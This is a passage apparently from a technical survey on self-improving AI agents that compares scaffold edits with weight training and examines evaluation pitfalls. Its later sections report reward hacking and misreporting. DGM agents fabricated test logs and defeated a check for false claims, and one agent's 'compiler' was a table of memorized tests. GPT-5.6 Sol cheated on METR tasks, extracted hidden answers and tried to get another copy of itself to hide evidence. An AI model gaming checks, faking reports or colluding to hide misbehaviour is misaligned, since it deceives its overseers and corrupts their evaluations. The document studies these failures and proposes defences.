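So does a larger experiment in *Scaling Trajectories for Complex Tasks through Recursive Self-Rewrite* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which ran the open model Qwen-3.8-27B under three different scaffolds on 2,929 difficult command-line tasks. After 14,598 attempts, 2,170 tasks (74%) remained unsolved under all three. But that is only about five attempts per task, and a better scaffold might solve some of the unsolved tasks.

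A fixed component can do a great deal in the right system. A processor's circuits never change, yet it can run any program given enough memory and time. Similarly, a model that can't multiply two 30-digit numbers directly can write a line of code that does. Chen and colleagues cite work showing that extra computation during a task can raise scores more than using the same computation on a larger model.

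Long tasks show how much a scaffold can add. If a model gets each step right with probability $q$, and the steps are independent, it completes $n$ steps without an error with probability

$$q^n$$

With $q = 0.99$ and 500 steps, the chance of completing the task is less than 1%. If the scaffold checks each step, catches every error and allows one retry, the chance of getting a step right rises to 0.9999, and the chance of completing the task rises to 95% with the same weights.

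By the same calculation, the reply works only if something can detect the errors and the model gets each step right at least some of the time. If the model always fails at one step and no tool can do that step for it, retries don't help. The ceiling is therefore likely to be high for long tasks made of easy, checkable steps, and much lower for tasks that depend on an idea the model doesn't have.

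Changing the scaffold can bring large gains on new tasks. Li and colleagues cite results from Self-Harness, a system that edits the scaffold while the model stays fixed. On held-out Terminal-Bench tasks, it raised one model's score from 40.5% to 61.9% and another's from 23.8% to 38.1%. These results don't show how close the new scaffolds came to the ceiling.

### How much scores vary with the scaffold and with the model

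The most careful measurement so far suggests that, among well-made scaffolds, the choice matters much less than the choice of model. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified. They also repeated runs with nothing changed, to see how much results vary by chance. On the 45 hardest tasks, the median share of tasks whose result changed was:

| What changed between two runs | Tasks with a different result |
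|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% |
| The scaffold | 13% |
| The model | 26% |

Swapping the scaffold changed about as many results as running the same agent again, and no scaffold was consistently the best. The weakest of the seven models solved 10 to 15 of these tasks, depending on the run and the scaffold, and the strongest, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 36 to 38.

Strong models also seem to need less from a scaffold than GPT-4 did in the SWE-agent experiment. Liu and Han removed Claude Code's file-editing tools in one test and its command line in another. In both tests, the number of tasks Claude Opus 5 solved, out of the same 45, changed by at most one.

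A few combinations did show large effects. Qwen3.8-27B scored eight to nine points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds on the easier tasks. The likely cause is that OpenCode doesn't prompt a model to continue when a reply reaches the maximum length. This ended 34 attempts, 33 of which failed. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent. A scaffold that suits one model may lower another's scores, so it makes sense to repeat the search after changing the model.

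Scaffolds had a more obvious effect on cost. With one model, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest but didn't solve detectably more tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) also finds that the scaffold mainly affects cost. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number in all three scaffolds.

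Studies that cover more benchmarks also show larger differences between models than between scaffolds. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) statistically separates the effects of model, scaffold and benchmark difficulty. The gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst scaffolds. In Agents' Last Exam, another benchmark that Liu and Han cite, five scaffolds with the same model were within 4.9 points of each other, while twelve models in the same scaffold spanned 16.8 points. These comparisons depend on which models and scaffolds the researchers included, because adding a very weak model or scaffold would widen the gap in its category.

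In other reports, the scaffold has a much larger effect. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compares seven scaffolds, with three runs of each combination of scaffold and model. It finds substantial differences between scaffolds running the same model. The Hermes Agent scaffold had the highest average score with all three models tested, which conflicts with the idea that no scaffold is better overall.

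Part of the disagreement probably comes from how well each scaffold fits the benchmark. In an earlier Claw-SWE-Bench result, one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. A large difference between scaffolds may therefore reflect a fault in one rather than a better design in the other. The type of task matters too. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how consistent model rankings remain when the scaffold changes, where 1 means perfect agreement. It found 0.852 on one benchmark and only 0.151 on another, though the second figure is very uncertain.

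This helps explain why the reported gains from scaffold searches are often large when the search starts from an agent with obvious faults, as DGM's did. A scaffold that already works well has fewer faults to remove. Before running a search, it makes sense to try two or three established scaffolds with the same model.

None of these studies compares a scaffold edit with a weight update. Swapping one model for another replaces the result of an entire training programme, and such a programme costs far more than a round of fine-tuning. A large difference between models therefore does not mean that fine-tuning a particular model will beat editing its scaffold.

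### Editing the scaffold and training the model in one loop

*RSIFlow* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of edit more directly. Its meta-agent reads records of a task agent's work and chooses whether to edit the agent's scaffold, fine-tune it on its own successful runs, or help it revise its answers. In one experiment, the researchers restricted the meta-agent to one of these options for five rounds. The task agent used Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

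| What the meta-agent could change | Code | Tool use | Search questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.3% | 29.7% | 34.5% |
| Scaffold only | 63.4% | 32.9% | 44.9% |
| Weights only | 50.3% | 32.2% | 44.7% |
| Answers only | 52.3% | 30.7% | 52.6% |
| Any of the three | 67.3% | 33.6% | 52.7% |

On code tasks, scaffold edits did much better than training, and on the other two kinds of task they did about equally well. But GPT-5.6 Sol, a far stronger model, wrote the scaffold edits, while the training data came from the small model's own runs. The result is therefore useful to someone with access to a strong model, but it doesn't show that scaffold edits are better in general. Being free to choose among all three clearly helped only on code.

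In RSIFlow's published example, the meta-agent made its changes in a sensible order. It first edited the scaffold to fix badly formatted output, then to catch claims of completion without evidence. When the remaining errors were mostly about meaning, it switched to training for two rounds.

Other systems from 2026 combine the two kinds of edit differently. According to Zhang and colleagues, Co-Harness and HarnessForge alternate between scaffold edits and training in a fixed order, and SIA lets a language model choose between them. HASE trains one model both to solve tasks and to edit its scaffold.

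The argument for alternating between scaffold and weight changes is that the scaffold determines which transcripts are available for training, and a newly trained model may work best with a different scaffold. In each cycle, *HELIX* (Fan and Huang, 2026) builds many scaffolds for the current model, trains the model on what they produce, and then rebuilds the scaffolds for the new model.

For the first stage, Fan and Huang combined parts of four open-source scaffolds into 64 new ones and ran each once on 100 programming tasks, using the same model. The original scaffold, Pi, solved 50 tasks, the best new one solved 52, and 23 of the new ones solved none. Together, the 65 scaffolds solved 79 different tasks, which Fan and Huang present as a 58% gain in coverage. But in a later test, Pi alone solved 72 of the same tasks at least once in ten attempts, so most of that gain could come from trying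 more often.

The second stage needs several attempts at the same task with different results. In one pair, both attempts fixed a bug in pytest, a Python testing tool, and passed the two tests for the fix, but one broke two older tests by removing a field that other code needed. The two tests for the fix would have marked both attempts as correct, whereas a model trained on such a pair might learn to check for side effects. Fan and Huang turned 200 attempts into 438 training records, including pairs like this one.

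They did not train a model on those records. HELIX has therefore completed only the first stage and prepared data for the second. They call the whole cycle recursive self-improvement, but nobody has yet tested it with this system.

Any system that does complete the cycle will need four scores to show what caused a gain. The scores here are invented:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
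| Old weights | 40% | 50% |
| New weights | 48% | 52% |

The whole system gained 12 points, from 40% to 52%. If the scaffold is changed first, it adds 10 points and the weights add two. If the weights are changed first, they add eight points and the scaffold adds four. In this example, the two changes partly fix the same failures, so neither has a single correct share of the credit. Readers can't see this from a report that gives only the starting and final scores.

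### Moving a scaffold's behaviour into the weights

A scaffold can help a model succeed at tasks it would otherwise fail, and the model can then train on those successes. This is a form of distillation, in which a model learns to reproduce the behaviour of a more capable system, in this case the same model with its scaffold.

Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on successful transcripts from scaffolds can lower its performance. They collected 2,001 such transcripts from their three scaffolds, removed the scaffolds' own messages, and fine-tuned Qwen-3.8-27B on the rest. In Terminus 2, the plainest of the three scaffolds, the model's average on Terminal-Bench 2 fell from 51.7% to 43.8%. In the failures they inspected, the model repeated the same actions without making progress. The transcripts probably taught it to rely on support that was no longer there.

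Their solution is to have the model solve each task again without that support:

1. The model turns a successful transcript into a runbook, which describes the main steps, useful checks and common mistakes.
2. In a separate call, the model reads the runbook and rejects it if it gives away the answer.
3. The model solves the task afresh in Terminus 2, with the runbook as private guidance.
4. The system keeps runs that pass the task's tests, and removes the runbook from the transcript before training.

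This produced 11,094 successful runs. The table gives the average share of tasks solved in one attempt, always in Terminus 2:

| Benchmark | Original model | Trained on the first transcripts | Trained on the new runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 51.7% | 43.8% | 70.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 0.0% | 1.4% | 6.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0.0% | 3.2% | 6.1% |
| Terminal-Bench Hard | 31.0% | 42.5% | 54.0% |

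The new runs clearly made better training data, but there were also more than five times as many of them, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of rewriting from the benefit of having more examples.

Training taught the model both to solve more tasks and to solve the same ones more reliably. With three attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2, the original model solved 51 when it used only the Terminus 2 scaffold and 61 when it made one attempt in each of the three scaffolds. The trained model solved 66 with three attempts in Terminus 2 alone. Training therefore increased the number of tasks solved by at least as much as using all three scaffolds did, and the trained model no longer needs the other two.

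If anything, the comparison favors the scaffolds. One of them runs the task's own tests whenever the model signals that it has finished, and prompts it to continue if they fail. This scaffold raised the original model's score on Terminal-Bench Hard from 33% to 66%, but an agent working on a new problem would not have those tests. The method is reasonable for collecting training data, because the trained model runs without access to the tests.

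### When scaffold work improves the weights

A scaffold edit leaves the weights $\theta$ unchanged, however much it raises the score. It contributes to a weight-level improvement only once a model is trained on what it produces and does better than the old model in the same scaffold. Li and colleagues' system meets both conditions. HELIX's training records don't yet, because no model has been trained on them. Saving transcripts, tools or lessons in files doesn't meet them either, even if the agent reads the files before every task.

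The improvement feeds back into the loop only if the new model also does some of the work of producing the next version. Li and colleagues stopped after one round, so their result doesn't show whether the trained model would produce better training data than the original did.

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, affects training less directly. Some of the programs it evolved sped up the training of Gemini, the family of models it runs on. Like FunSearch, it evolves programs for outside problems, and it doesn't edit its own scaffold or choose its models' training data. Chen and colleagues cite it as an example of discovered algorithms feeding back into the infrastructure of AI development.

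The benefit depends on how much of the training time the faster program affects. If an operation takes a share $f$ of the total, and a new program makes it $s$ times as fast, the training run takes

$$1 - f + \frac{f}{s}$$

of its former time. For example, if the operation takes 10% of the time and becomes 1.25 times as fast, the whole run gets 2% shorter. Even an infinitely fast version would save only 10%.

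Shortening a training run saves computing time, but if the run produces the same weights, the model is no better. The weights improve only if the developers use the saved time for more training or more experiments. Even then, AlphaEvolve has improved itself only if the new model makes it better at finding programs, and people make most of the decisions along the way. The same reasoning applies to AI companies whose agents write training code.

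## Checking that the system has not gamed its evaluator

A loop keeps the versions that score well, whether it edits the scaffold or the weights. It therefore also keeps any version that scores higher without doing the task better. Raising the score in a way the evaluator's designers did not intend is called reward hacking. It does not require an intent to cheat, because an ordinary bug in the scoring code can have the same effect.

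### Why a loop favours versions that game the score

If a coding agent games its evaluator inside a self-rewriting loop, later versions start from its code and inherit the trick, so the damage extends beyond the one result that would be spoiled outside a loop. A longer search is also more likely to produce rare tricks. If one edit in 200 games the evaluator, the chance of at least one such edit is 33% in a search of 80 edits and 92% in a search of 500.

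Selection then gives such an edit far more influence than its rarity suggests. SICA always lets the best version so far write the next one, so a version with a false score near the maximum could keep writing new versions for the rest of the run. In DGM, an agent with a false score of 100% and no children would have about twice the selection weight of an agent that really solves half its tasks. HGM would also count the false passes of the agent's descendants in its favour.

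Zelikman and colleagues saw this kind of selection with STOP's budget limits. When they did not strictly enforce the limits, most programs respected them at first, but programs that ignored them scored higher, so the improver picked those.

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far a visible score can drift from the quality of the program. Their 30 tasks range from writing a JSON parser to writing an operating system kernel. The agent can run tests that check each feature separately, while hidden tests check whether the features work together, as the specification requires. For a database, the visible tests might check joining and grouping one at a time, and a hidden test might need both in one query. The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

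$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code scored 43 to 48 points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones with each of three search methods. Codex had its largest gap between visible and hidden scores with a method that always keeps the version with the best visible score. OpenCode had its largest gap with a different method, so changing the search method does not reliably reduce the gap. Longer searches did not close it either.

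Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad. An honest but failed attempt to connect two features also produces a gap. At the other extreme, one agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs. Selecting on the visible tests cannot distinguish either program from a good one.

### STOP's accuracy of 1,000%

In STOP's parity task, a program has to label 20 strings. The researchers' first scoring code counted the correct labels and divided by the number of strings:

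```python
acc = np.sum(y_hat == y) / n_test
```

Here `y_hat` holds the program's labels and `y` holds the correct labels. The researchers had not considered that a program might return its labels in an array of the wrong shape. When one did, the code raised no error and reported an "accuracy" of over 1,000%.

The way NumPy, the Python library in this line, compares arrays probably explains the figure. If the program's labels form a column and the right labels form a flat list, NumPy compares every label in the column with every label in the list. That makes 400 comparisons instead of 20, but the code still divides by 20. Suppose half the labels on each side are ones:

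| Program | Comparisons | Matches | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses, in a flat list | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| All correct, in a flat list | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Guesses, in a column | 400 | 200 | 1,000% |

The error then carries over to the score of the improver that wrote the program. STOP scores an improver by its average over five copies of the task. If four of the resulting programs score 60% and the fifth scores 1,000%, the average is 248%. An improver whose programs are scored correctly can't get more than 100%, so STOP selects the one that produced the faulty program and uses it to write the next round. From then on, a rewrite that returned its labels in the right shape would look like a large drop in performance.

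Checking the shape of the answer and rejecting scores above 100% would have prevented this. A person could easily notice the error because the score was impossible, but a bug that added five points would have looked like ordinary progress. The evaluator is therefore worth testing before a loop starts, by giving it empty, random and badly formatted answers and checking that they score badly.

In a separate test, fewer than 1% of the 10,000 improvers that GPT-4 proposed dropped a safety restriction. The researchers generated each proposal from the seed, independently of the others, so the figure does not show how common such improvers would become after several rounds of selection.

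### DGM's test runs that never happened

When its context contained a very long transcript, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as ordinary text instead of calling the tool. Zhang and colleagues published an example in which the agent reported that six tests of Django's database code had passed in 0.001 seconds and explained what each test had verified, although it had not run any of them. Sakana AI points out that the false log became part of the agent's context, so the agent went on as if its changes had passed.

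The false log could not raise the agent's SWE-bench score directly, because the benchmark runs its own tests. But it would raise the score in any loop that relied on the agent's own report of the result. The scaffold should therefore keep its own record of which tools ran and what they returned.

Zhang and colleagues then asked DGM to solve the problem. They ran it for 150 rounds, tested each agent on three SWE-bench tasks, and gave each agent up to two points for using tools without making up results. Some versions defeated the check for false claims, and one of them received a perfect 2.0. The best version that did not defeat the check scored 1.67. Choosing the agent with the highest score would therefore have selected one that had not solved the problem.

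### When a higher score undermines learning

An evaluator with no bugs can still give meaningless scores. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study a learner that picks a rule to fit labelled examples and can also change the set of rules it picks from.

In their example, the learner uses the sign of a polynomial to label numbers between −1 and 1 as positive or negative examples. A polynomial of degree $d$ can change sign up to $d$ times. Raising the degree never worsens the best possible fit to the known examples, because all the simpler polynomials remain available. But with $n$ different numbers, a polynomial of degree $n-1$ can fit any set of labels, even random ones, so a perfect fit at that degree is no evidence that the polynomial will label the next number correctly.

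Each increase in the degree can look like an improvement, yet together they can make it impossible to generalize. Wang and colleagues call this conflict the utility-learning tension. They measure the flexibility of a family by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples that it can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree $d$, this is $d+1$. They prove that a self-modifying learner keeps its general guarantee of learning from a finite sample if and only if

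$$\text{VC}(\mathcal{G}_{\text{reach}}) \le K < \infty$$

where $\mathcal{G}_{\text{reach}}$ contains every rule that the learner's edits could ever make available.

They also propose a way to stay within this limit, called Two-Gate. It accepts an edit only if the new family lies inside a larger one whose VC dimension is at most $K$, and if the error on separate validation examples falls by at least $2\epsilon + \tau$. Leaving out a constant factor,

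$$\epsilon = \sqrt{\frac{K + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

for $n$ validation examples and a probability $\delta$ that the estimate fails. The measured error of each version may be wrong by up to $\epsilon$, so a fall of $2\epsilon$ could be an illusion. Only the extra $\tau$ is sure to be a real improvement.

The rule is hard to satisfy with few examples. With $K = 10$, $\delta = 0.05$ and 60 examples, $\epsilon$ is about 0.47, so the error would have to fall by more than 93 percentage points. Reducing $\epsilon$ to 0.05 would take about 5,200 examples.

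These results cover the worst case and assume that examples come independently from one fixed distribution. They apply only loosely to a scaffold around a fixed model. Limiting the length of the code would not help much because, as with the bound for STOP, even short programs would need far more tasks than SWE-bench contains. For coding agents, the theory is more useful as a warning than as a rule for accepting edits. Wang and colleagues describe the same pattern in a coding agent. The visible tests seem to justify every edit, while the range of programs the agent can reach grows faster than the evidence.

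The guarantee also depends on protecting the rule that decides which edits to accept. If a system can edit that rule, it may gain by weakening it. A second rule could guard the first, but it would need protection too, and Wang and colleagues do not claim to have solved this problem. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the argument to correcting an agent after it has modified itself. If the agent's flexibility has grown without limit, it may no longer generalize from a finite amount of feedback.

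### A rule on cheating, fixed beforehand

The choice of how to score detected cheating can greatly change an evaluation's result. In June 2026, METR, a research organization that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. METR defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

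| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The first figure is about level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The last is more than 20 times higher. Long tasks strongly influence these estimates, but The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones.

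METR was testing a finished model, but the same choice affects which agents a self-improvement loop selects. Suppose two agents each solve four of ten tasks honestly. The first fails the remaining six, and the second cheats on them.

| Rule for cheating | Honest agent | Cheating agent |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 40% | 40% |
| Discard | 40% | 100% |
| Count as success | 40% | 100% |

Discarding the attempts lets an agent remove hard tasks from its own score by cheating on them. Counting them as failures is the only one of the three rules that gives a cheating agent no advantage. This rule can understate a model's ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Developers should choose a rule before they see the results, so that they cannot pick the one that gives the most flattering figure.

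This kind of rule works only on cheating that someone detects. If half the cheating goes unnoticed in the example above, the dishonest agent scores 70%. METR also thinks the wording of the prompt and the task can affect how often a model cheats, so a new scaffold may change the rate even if the model stays the same.

### Scoring on private tasks

AIDE², a system that rewrites an AI research agent, separates the score the agent works with from the score that decides its future. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, give the agent a public score while it works on a task. They then grade its final solution on private data and average over $T$ tasks:

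$$g(a) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t^{\text{private}}(\hat{x}_t)$$

Here $\hat{x}_t$ is the solution that agent $a$ chose to return for task $t$. An agent cannot raise this grade by memorizing the public answers. During the run, reward hacking on a separate set of tasks fell from 55% to 32%, though private grading may not be the cause. Zhang and colleagues provide more direct evidence that secrecy helps. They found that DGM's agents gamed the evaluation more often when they could see the functions that checked for false claims.

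Private data would not have prevented STOP's 1,000% accuracy, because the same line of code would have inflated the score on hidden strings just as much. An agent may also gain access to data that is meant to be private. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol had exposed information about a hidden test suite in one task and extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer in another. It is safer to keep the private tests on a separate machine and run them only after the agent has finished.

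Repeated selection also reveals some information about the private tasks. AIDE²'s improver reads the private grades of all earlier versions before it proposes the next one. Over many rounds, a search can therefore overfit to the private tasks without cheating.

### An evaluator the system cannot edit

A system that rewrites its own improvement procedure needs clear limits that keep it from changing its evaluator. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026) uses one model at three levels, where it performs tasks, rewrites the scaffold for those tasks, and rewrites the strategy for changing the scaffold. The code that runs the top level stays frozen, and the system cannot change the scores or the division of tasks into training and test sets. The system still improved its score by 39.3 points on BabyAI, a text-based game. This gain shows that a self-improving system can make progress under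 these restrictions, but it does not show how much gaming they prevented.

The boundary stops a system from rewriting its own scores, and it can also protect an acceptance rule such as Two-Gate. It doesn't fix faults already in the evaluator. STOP's improvers could call the scoring function but not edit it, and one of their programs still received an impossible score. Protecting the scoring code is also not enough if the system supplies the evidence the evaluator uses.

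### Reading the code changes and traces

Review can catch a fault that the score rewards. Sakana AI says DGM's archive, which records every change, made the false 2.0 score easy to detect. The version with that score was only two edits away from the starting agent, so there was little code to read. In a long run, changes may accumulate faster than people can review them. A sensible minimum is to read every edit behind the final version and every edit that produced a sudden jump in the score.

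Traces, the records of what an agent did and wrote during a task, are harder to judge than code. DGM's false test log was detailed and plausible, and a reviewer could expose it only by comparing it with the real tool calls. Some models may also try to mislead a reviewer. METR describes incidents, shared by OpenAI, in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

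METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught these incidents, but warned that a later model that misbehaved much less might only have learned to avoid detection. For this reason, METR approves of OpenAI's choice not to train against the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. The same problem can arise in a self-improvement loop that rejects every version with a suspicious trace, because this favours both versions that behave well and versions whose bad behaviour doesn't show in the trace. Keeping some of the review out of the selection process reduces this effect.

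### Evaluators that become harder

A fixed evaluator eventually stops distinguishing better agents from worse ones. In University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis*, an article from July 2026, the researcher Alex Iacob calls the test "a ceiling the agent cannot climb past". Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, let the evaluator improve along with the agents. The search runs in stages called epochs:

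1. One evaluator stays frozen for the whole epoch and scores every agent.
2. Meanwhile, the system develops rival evaluators and tests them on a fixed set of examples with known answers.
3. At the end of the epoch, a rival replaces the old evaluator only if it has a higher cautious estimate of its accuracy on those examples.
4. The system deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator, and rescores earlier agents when the search returns to them.

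Without the fourth step, the system would compare scores from a lenient evaluator with scores from a strict one. When Iacob and colleagues left the old scores in place, replacing the evaluator hardly changed the ranking of agents.

The third step limits how much harm a bad replacement can do. If every estimate is within $\eta$ of the evaluator's true accuracy $Q$, then

$$Q(\text{new}) \ge Q(\text{old}) - 2\eta$$

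With estimates accurate to five points, a new evaluator could therefore be up to ten points worse than the old one.

For coding, the system develops a code reviewer alongside the coding agent and uses both the reviewer's verdicts and the benchmark's tests. On held-out tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark, its agent solved 82.1%, compared with 75.0% for an agent from an HGM-style search with a fixed evaluator. Both agents ran GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting. The percentages would fit a test set of 28 tasks, which would make the lead only two tasks. On Polyglot, the system's lead was smaller, 71.7% to 69.9%, though its search used fewer tokens.

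Those results measure performance. The experiments on writing and reviewing scientific papers provide more evidence about gaming. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human-written ones. A writing agent could exploit that bias without writing better papers. The Red Queen system collected AI-written papers that a reviewer had accepted before it was replaced, and rewarded later reviewers for rejecting them. This produced a reviewer that accepted AI-written and human-written papers at similar rates and agreed with the known decisions 80% of the time. However, it was less accurate overall than the more lenient reviewer, and the system also rewards reviewers for rejecting any good papers in the collection.

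The writing agents also had a higher average acceptance rate, 40.5% compared with 21.8% for the fixed-evaluator search. But all four reviewers on the panel were AI systems, and one came from the Red Queen search. In an experiment on mathematical proofs, which also used a Red Queen grader, the Red Queen agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for an agent designed by people. Without that grader, the scores were 4.03 and 4.08. The margins of error are large, but the Red Queen agent's small lead depended on a grader from the same search.

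The fixed examples limit how far the evaluators can drift, but Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that the known answers may also cap how good an evaluator can become. This is one reason they added the reward for rejecting papers. If neither the examples nor that reward exposes a trick, a new evaluator can miss it as the old one did. The University of Cambridge article describes the work as preliminary and says longer searches are needed to show how far the method can go.

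## Checking that the gain is not just extra attempts, chance or benchmark fitting

A score can be misleading even if nobody has gamed the evaluator. The top scaffold in a search may have scored highest because of extra attempts at the same tasks, a close fit to those particular tasks, or luck, and each possibility needs its own check.

### Trying again with the old scaffold

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, asked whether searching for a better scaffold beats simply trying each task again. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the 89-task benchmark, with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. The starting scaffold gave the model a command line and nothing else. Every method had a budget of five attempts per task:

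- Parallel sampling makes five independent attempts with the starting scaffold.
- Sequential refinement keeps the same scaffold, but each new attempt starts from a summary of the previous one.
- Scaffold evolution attempts every task once per round, then rewrites the one scaffold that all the tasks share.
- Per-task rewriting gives each task its own scaffold and revises it after each attempt.

Wang and colleagues evolved scaffolds with AHE, the system from *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), which edits prompts, tools and memory after studying organized records of earlier runs. AHE normally also looks for scaffolds that others have already tuned for the benchmark. The researchers turned this off because a borrowed scaffold would have hidden how much the evolution itself achieved.

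They ran the comparison once without access to the benchmark's tests and once with it. The table gives averages over the three models.

| Method | Without tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@1 | With tests, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 68.2% | 67.6% | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3% | 82.0% | 82.0% |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3% | 76.9% | 87.1% |
| Scaffold evolution | 67.4% | 69.7% | 79.0% |
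| Per-task rewriting | 71.8% | 75.5% | 85.6% |

Without tests, the model had to judge its own work. Choosing the best of five attempts added about four points, and all three models improved. Scaffold evolution scored slightly below the starting scaffold, mostly because GPT-5.4 fell from 75.3% to 69.7%.

Parallel sampling scored 82.0%, but the tests also picked its final answer, so a success in any of the five attempts counted and its pass@1 and pass@5 are the same. Someone fixing a new bug rarely has a finished test suite for picking out the right patch, so the lead over scaffold evolution's 69.7% wouldn't carry over to ordinary use. On pass@5, where scaffold evolution also gets credit for any success, the gap shrinks to three points.

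That comparison still counts against scaffold evolution, because its five attempts solved no more tasks than five attempts with the original scaffold, even though there was room to improve. If every task had a 67.6% chance of success, five attempts would solve over 99% of them. The original scaffold solved only 82.0% in five attempts, so there are some tasks it almost never solves, and a better scaffold ought to solve some of those.

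The budget counts only attempts at the tasks. AHE also calls the model to analyse records and write edits, so scaffold evolution probably used more computation than parallel sampling. But AHE ran for only five rounds, compared with 20 in a typical Meta-Harness run and 80 in DGM's, so it might have done better with more rounds.

### Failures that retries cannot fix

Retries help when an attempt fails by bad luck, but they do little when the scaffold causes the same failure every time. Shah and Kathrotia started from a scaffold that stopped after 12 turns and kept every file and command output in the prompt. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, it solved two of 40 held-out tasks from SWE-bench Lite. Most runs used up all 12 turns rereading large files. Making three attempts and ranking them without the tests also solved two tasks and used twice as many tokens.

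Shah and Kathrotia then let a stronger model edit one part of the scaffold at a time, and kept only edits that passed a check on separate validation tasks. The resulting scaffold shortened old output and prevented the agent from finishing without a tested change. It solved 16 of the 40 tasks using 46.7 thousand tokens per task, compared with 114.8 thousand for the starting scaffold, so extra computation can't explain the gain.

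Test-time scaling might explain another result from the same experiment. When the stronger model could rewrite the whole scaffold without restrictions, the new version solved 17 tasks, but it allowed 28 turns instead of 12 and used almost four times as many tokens as the original. The old scaffold with 28 turns would have been a useful baseline. Test-time scaling can affect a comparison this way even when every agent gets one attempt, so the budget has to limit tokens per task as well as attempts.

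### New tasks from the same benchmark

To check for benchmark fitting, Wang and colleagues divided Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for choosing a scaffold and 34 for the final test.

| Model | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 53.0% |
| Average | 63.2% | 63.2% |

Wang and colleagues interpret this as severe overfitting. That seems too strong, because scaffold evolution had gained only 2.1 points on average even when it searched and tested on the same 89 tasks, so there was little gain to lose. The result is stronger evidence that this short search found nothing generally useful.

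In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) found a clearer case of fitting. They asked coding agents to improve working agents on five benchmarks and let them test their changes on development tasks. The versions with the best development scores gained 13.1 points on those tasks but 1.8 on held-out ones. Only 13 of the 25 versions beat the agent they started from, and nine did worse.

The code often showed why a gain on the development set did not carry over to held-out tasks. On PinchBench, one coding agent wrote a router that looked for keywords in a task and then followed a prepared plan for that kind of task. The plans covered the categories in the development set. The new version scored 59.4 points higher on that set but 15.1 points lower on the held-out tasks, although both sets came from the same pool.

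### Gains that survive a change of benchmark

Held-out tasks from the same benchmark share its format, tools and often grading style, so a scaffold fitted to these features can still do well on the held-out tasks. Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, therefore tested evolved scaffolds on other benchmarks too. In their main comparison, each method searched on 120 tasks from Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work. They then tested the scaffolds on 40 new Harvey LAB tasks and on three benchmarks of other professional work. They used Claude Opus 4.8 throughout.

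| Method | Search tasks | New Harvey LAB tasks | Three other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scaffold | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 million |
| Search without restrictions | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 million |
| AHE | 90.7 | 88.7 | 39.2 | 3.82 million |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 million |

All three searches gained about two points on the new Harvey LAB tasks, so those tasks hardly separate the methods. On the other benchmarks, AHE and the unrestricted search kept almost none of their gains. Meta-Harness gained only about one point there, although it had the highest score of all on the search tasks (93.0).

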